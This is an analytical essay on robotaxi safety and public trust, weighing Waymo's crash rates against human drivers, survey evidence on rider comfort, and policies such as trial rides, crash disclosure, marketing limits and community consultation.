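Waymo has published crash rates for its robotaxis up to June 2026. It compares them with the rates of police-reported crashes for human drivers in the same cities, giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

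| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

For five-mile rides, the first row equals about one injury crash per 300,000 rides with Waymo and one per 53,000 with an average human driver. These figures count crashes in which anyone was hurt, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles, regardless of fault.

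The figure for serious crashes is uncertain because it rests on very few events. Waymo's cars had about three such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two serious crashes over the 8.6 million miles its cars have driven there. Cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about a 15% chance of having none over that distance. The Atlanta evidence on crashes with injuries of any severity is much stronger. Waymo's cars had about seven of these crashes where human drivers would have had more than 50.

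The comparison has other limits:

- The human figures leave out freeways, and none of the cities gets much snow.
- The average human driver includes drunk and distracted ones, so the advantage over a careful, sober driver is probably smaller.
- Waymo puts a crash in a separate "unknown" category if it can't obtain the police report in time, so its count of serious crashes may be slightly low.
- Human drivers don't report every crash. Waymo corrects for this in the figures for injuries of any severity, but not for airbags or serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look somewhat safer than they are.

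Quartz (2026) notes that analysts have raised a further point, that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped.

None of these limits comes close to reversing the result for injuries. People in Waymo's cities have less reason to fear a crash in its cars than in a car with an average driver. Yet when YouGov asked Americans which is currently safer to ride in, 65% chose a car with a human driver and only 7% chose a driverless car. In Los Angeles, where few residents consider robotaxis safe from crashes, Waymo's injury crash rate is 65% lower than that of human drivers. The university's researchers point out that some of those residents may have been thinking of how other drivers behave around robotaxis.

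But people answering a question about "driverless cars" may be thinking of other companies, and Waymo's record can't show that another company's cars are safe. Someone in a snowy city without robotaxis is right to be less sure that driverless cars are safe than someone in Phoenix.

### Does riding make people comfortable?

In the Transportation Heartbeat survey, 72% of people who had ridden in a self-driving car said they would be comfortable riding alone in one, compared with 21% of those who had not. Batur and Pendyala write that "nothing matters more than firsthand experience". The 51-point gap is the largest in their survey, but it doesn't show that riding in one made people comfortable.

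The whole gap in comfort between riders and non-riders could arise even if riding changed nobody's mind, as long as comfortable people were about eight times as likely as others to ride. Riders are 7% of adults and 72% of them are comfortable, so comfortable riders make up about 5% of adults. Another 19.5% of adults are comfortable but have never ridden (21% of the remaining 93%). About one comfortable person in five has therefore taken a ride, compared with about one in 38 among everyone else.

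Differences that large do exist between groups. People aged 25 to 44 are more than ten times as likely to have ridden as people over 64, and those with graduate degrees are nearly six times as likely as those with some college education. Both groups are also more comfortable with the cars. Taking a ride doesn't change a person's age or education, so riders must have differed from other people beforehand.

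Suppose instead that riders started out like everybody else, with 21% of them comfortable. Riding would then have made almost two-thirds of the others comfortable. That seems too many, given that in a before-and-after study by Xie and colleagues, two robotaxi rides raised newcomers' trust by 0.59 points on a seven-point scale. If trust scores have a standard deviation of about 1.2 points, that is half a standard deviation. A shift of that size would raise the share of comfortable people from 21% to about 38%, closing a third of the gap between riders and everybody else.

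This estimate is very rough because it assumes that trust and comfort move together and relies on 16 volunteers, who may have been easier or harder to win over than other people. Still, it suggests that both explanations are partly true and that selection may matter more. Unequal access to robotaxis is probably not the main cause. In the San Francisco Bay Area, where robotaxis are common, Guirado and colleagues still found a gap of nearly 40 points between riders and other people in the share who trusted the cars to be safe.

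Insurance Journal (2019) reported AAA's finding that people who used driver assistance systems were 68% more likely to trust partly automated cars, and concluded that familiarity "appears to be key to easing anxiety". But here too, people who already trusted the technology may have been more willing to buy it.

### Fifteen minutes on a Berlin shuttle

In *Amused, accepted, and used?*, Zoellick, Kuhlmey and colleagues (2019) gave a questionnaire to 125 passengers as they got off small automated shuttles. The passengers were visitors to two hospital campuses in Berlin on an evening in June 2018. Each ride lasted 10 to 15 minutes and followed a fixed route at up to 12 km/h, with an operator aboard who could take over.

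On a scale from 3 to 15, the passengers' amusement averaged 11.7 and their fear averaged 3.9, with at least half giving fear the lowest possible score. But their trust averaged only 3.3 out of 5, slightly above the middle of the scale, which suggests that people who feel no fear on a ride do not necessarily trust the vehicle very much.

Fear was nearly unrelated to trust (a correlation of −0.07) and weakly related to the intention to use automated vehicles (−0.26). These correlations are poor evidence that fear is unimportant, because the passengers' fear hardly varied. Zoellick and colleagues suggest that anxiety might have been a better emotion to measure than fear on a slow, accompanied ride.

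The study also cannot show that the ride calmed anyone, because nobody answered the questions beforehand. The passengers had chosen to board at a science festival and were 33 years old on average. Even if the ride reassured them, they may have been relying on the operator rather than the shuttle.

### Trial rides

Free rides are the obvious policy response to the gap between riders and non-riders. Matthew Conde of AAA Idaho expects some fears to "quickly subside" as people experience the technology themselves. The small studies of first rides partly support this, although some of the gain in trust may fade between rides.

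A city could find out how well free rides work by offering them to a random half of the people on a list and later surveying everyone, including those who turned the offer down. The effect of riding on the people who ride because of the offer is then:

effect of riding = (difference in comfort between the halves) / (difference in the share who rode)

For example, suppose 30% of the people offered a ride take one, and 5% of the others ride anyway. If 31% of all those offered a ride are comfortable afterwards, compared with 21% of the others, riding made 40% of the additional riders comfortable (10 percentage points divided by 25). This assumes that the offer itself doesn't affect the comfort of people who don't ride. The calculation also doesn't measure how riding would affect people too frightened to accept, whom a government might most want to reach.

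Even if trial rides make people more willing to ride, an uneventful ride tells them as little about rare failures in a robotaxi as it does in a car with driver assistance. A robotaxi that injured people ten times as often as Waymo's would still complete about 29,999 of every 30,000 five-mile rides without hurting anybody, so nearly all its first-time passengers would be reassured. Rides can show people whether the car brakes smoothly and whether they can bear having no driver, but to judge the risk of a crash they also need the crash record pooled across many rides.

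### Statistics and campaigns

A safety campaign could provide that record. It would mainly affect anxiety, and perhaps contempt for the cars' driving, but it would do little for someone angry about lost jobs.

YouGov found that 34% of Americans expect widespread use of driverless cars to increase road deaths and injuries, 21% expect a decrease and 29% are not sure. People who are unsure are presumably easier to persuade than those who have decided.

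In *Why do people resist AI-based autonomous cars?*, Park, Kim and Moon (2025) report a July 2019 survey of 2,000 South Koreans. Acceptance of self-driving cars was related to people's knowledge of the technology (meaning familiarity rather than expertise), their image of it and the risks they saw in it. Park and colleagues describe these as influences on acceptance, but people who like self-driving cars may also read more about them.

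Laboratory evidence is less encouraging, because information given beforehand made little difference to people's trust once they had watched a self-driving car drive. Most people have never watched one, so an information campaign may have more effect on their trust.

Believing that self-driving cars are safe may not be enough to make people willing to ride in them. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* reports that most Londoners feel uncomfortable with the cars, even though they tend to believe the cars will one day be as safe as human drivers. Because this belief is about the future, their discomfort may be a reasonable response to today's cars. A London campaign could not honestly present Phoenix's crash rate as London's.

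### Disclosure after crashes

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. That spring, 73% of American drivers surveyed by AAA were too afraid to ride in a self-driving car, up from 63% in the previous survey, according to Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018). The timing suggests that the crash contributed to the increase, though other news could have too.

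American regulators already require companies to report crashes involving self-driving cars, including minor ones, and they publish the reports. Disclosure probably won't reduce fear right after a crash, and may increase it. It is more likely to prevent anger and contempt, since people who learn that a company hid something have good reason to despise it. Ardary (2026), in *Poll*, reports that Texans support the idea of self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies.

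Disclosure also helps people judge the risk, but only if they get rates as well as counts. Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, that means two or three injury crashes a week. If the fleet doubled, there would be twice as many crashes, and a reader who saw only the headlines would reasonably conclude that the cars were getting worse, even though passengers would be in no more danger.

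### Limits on marketing

Marketing rules address unwarranted confidence, so they may well lower people's willingness to let a car drive, which is the purpose of such rules for driver assistance. According to Puma, AAA wants the names of these systems to reflect what they can do and warns against giving the impression that the car is driving itself.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further by making it an offence to use certain terms to market vehicles that the government has not authorised as self-driving, or to market them in ways likely to confuse people about whether they can drive themselves. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but much of it depends on later regulations. In 2025 the government consulted on which terms to reserve for authorised vehicles, and it planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027. GLA noted in 2026 that no company had yet launched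 a commercial robotaxi service in the UK, although Uber, Lyft and the British company Wayve were seeking approval to carry passengers in London.

Such rules could help robotaxis indirectly. If drivers call every system "self-driving", a crash caused by an inattentive driver using driver assistance may frighten people away from cars that need no driver. Reserving the word for driverless cars would make the two kinds of system easier to tell apart. This benefit is plausible but depends on people noticing what the words mean.

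### A local say and a way to stop the car

About three in four Americans think communities should have a say in how AI is used in transport, and the same share want to be able to take manual control of a self-driving car if something goes wrong. Batur and Pendyala found that people who had ridden in one were about three times as likely as those who hadn't to trust AI-powered transport to be more reliable, but just as likely to want community input and manual control. These wishes therefore don't seem to come from inexperience, and trial rides are unlikely to remove them.

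Consultation is meant mostly to address anger, such as that of residents who object that a company started using their streets without asking. It has to happen before the city decides, because hearings held afterward may make residents more contemptuous than no hearings at all. Residents who are given a real say can also reject the cars. In a YouGov poll, 51% of Americans said they would oppose robotaxis in their own city or town, and 31% said they would support them.

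The survey question on communities doesn't measure how strong a say people want. A say could mean anything from a public meeting about pick-up points to a veto, and many of those who agreed would probably differ on the details.

A right to stop the car is meant to reduce passengers' anxiety about being helpless. People asked for something slightly different, which was to take manual control. That means steering and braking, and some vehicles have no steering wheel. Regulators could instead require a button that makes the car pull over somewhere safe. This would be useful whenever a passenger notices a real fault, whether or not it reduces anxiety.

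### Raising acceptance or earning trust

People who favour these policies disagree about what they are for. One view is that governments should try to raise acceptance of robotaxis, much as they campaign for seat belt use, because delay leads to avoidable deaths. Waymo estimates that its cars prevent about one serious-injury crash every eight days, and adds that some doctors regard such a record as a public health breakthrough. If the estimate is right, people who choose ordinary taxis out of unjustified fear face a needless risk, and so do the people around them.

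The estimate assumes that each robotaxi mile replaces a mile driven by an average human driver. Some passengers would otherwise have taken a train, walked or stayed at home, and robotaxis also drive empty between fares. They therefore probably prevent fewer crashes than estimated, but the number could still be large if they replaced much of the driving in a city.

The other view is that companies should earn trust, and that governments should provide the oversight people need to judge whether they have. Most of the public seems to agree. YouGov found that 71% of Americans want more regulation of driverless cars and 6% want less. In London, only 17% would trust robotaxi companies with their personal data. Treating these people as merely frightened would overlook their concerns about regulation and privacy.

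Oversight can also do harm. If a regulator takes an extra year to approve a service as safe as Waymo's, people will be hurt in crashes that its cars would have avoided. Those people are hard to identify, but anyone killed by an approved robotaxi will be named in the news, so regulators have an incentive to move too slowly.

A government that only wants more people to ride and one that wants trust to be deserved could both support publishing crash rates, which give people a reason to ride or refuse, depending on the record. They would disagree most about companies with little record of their own. The first would welcome people trusting a new company because Waymo's cars are safe, while the second would want people to wait for the new company's own crash figures.
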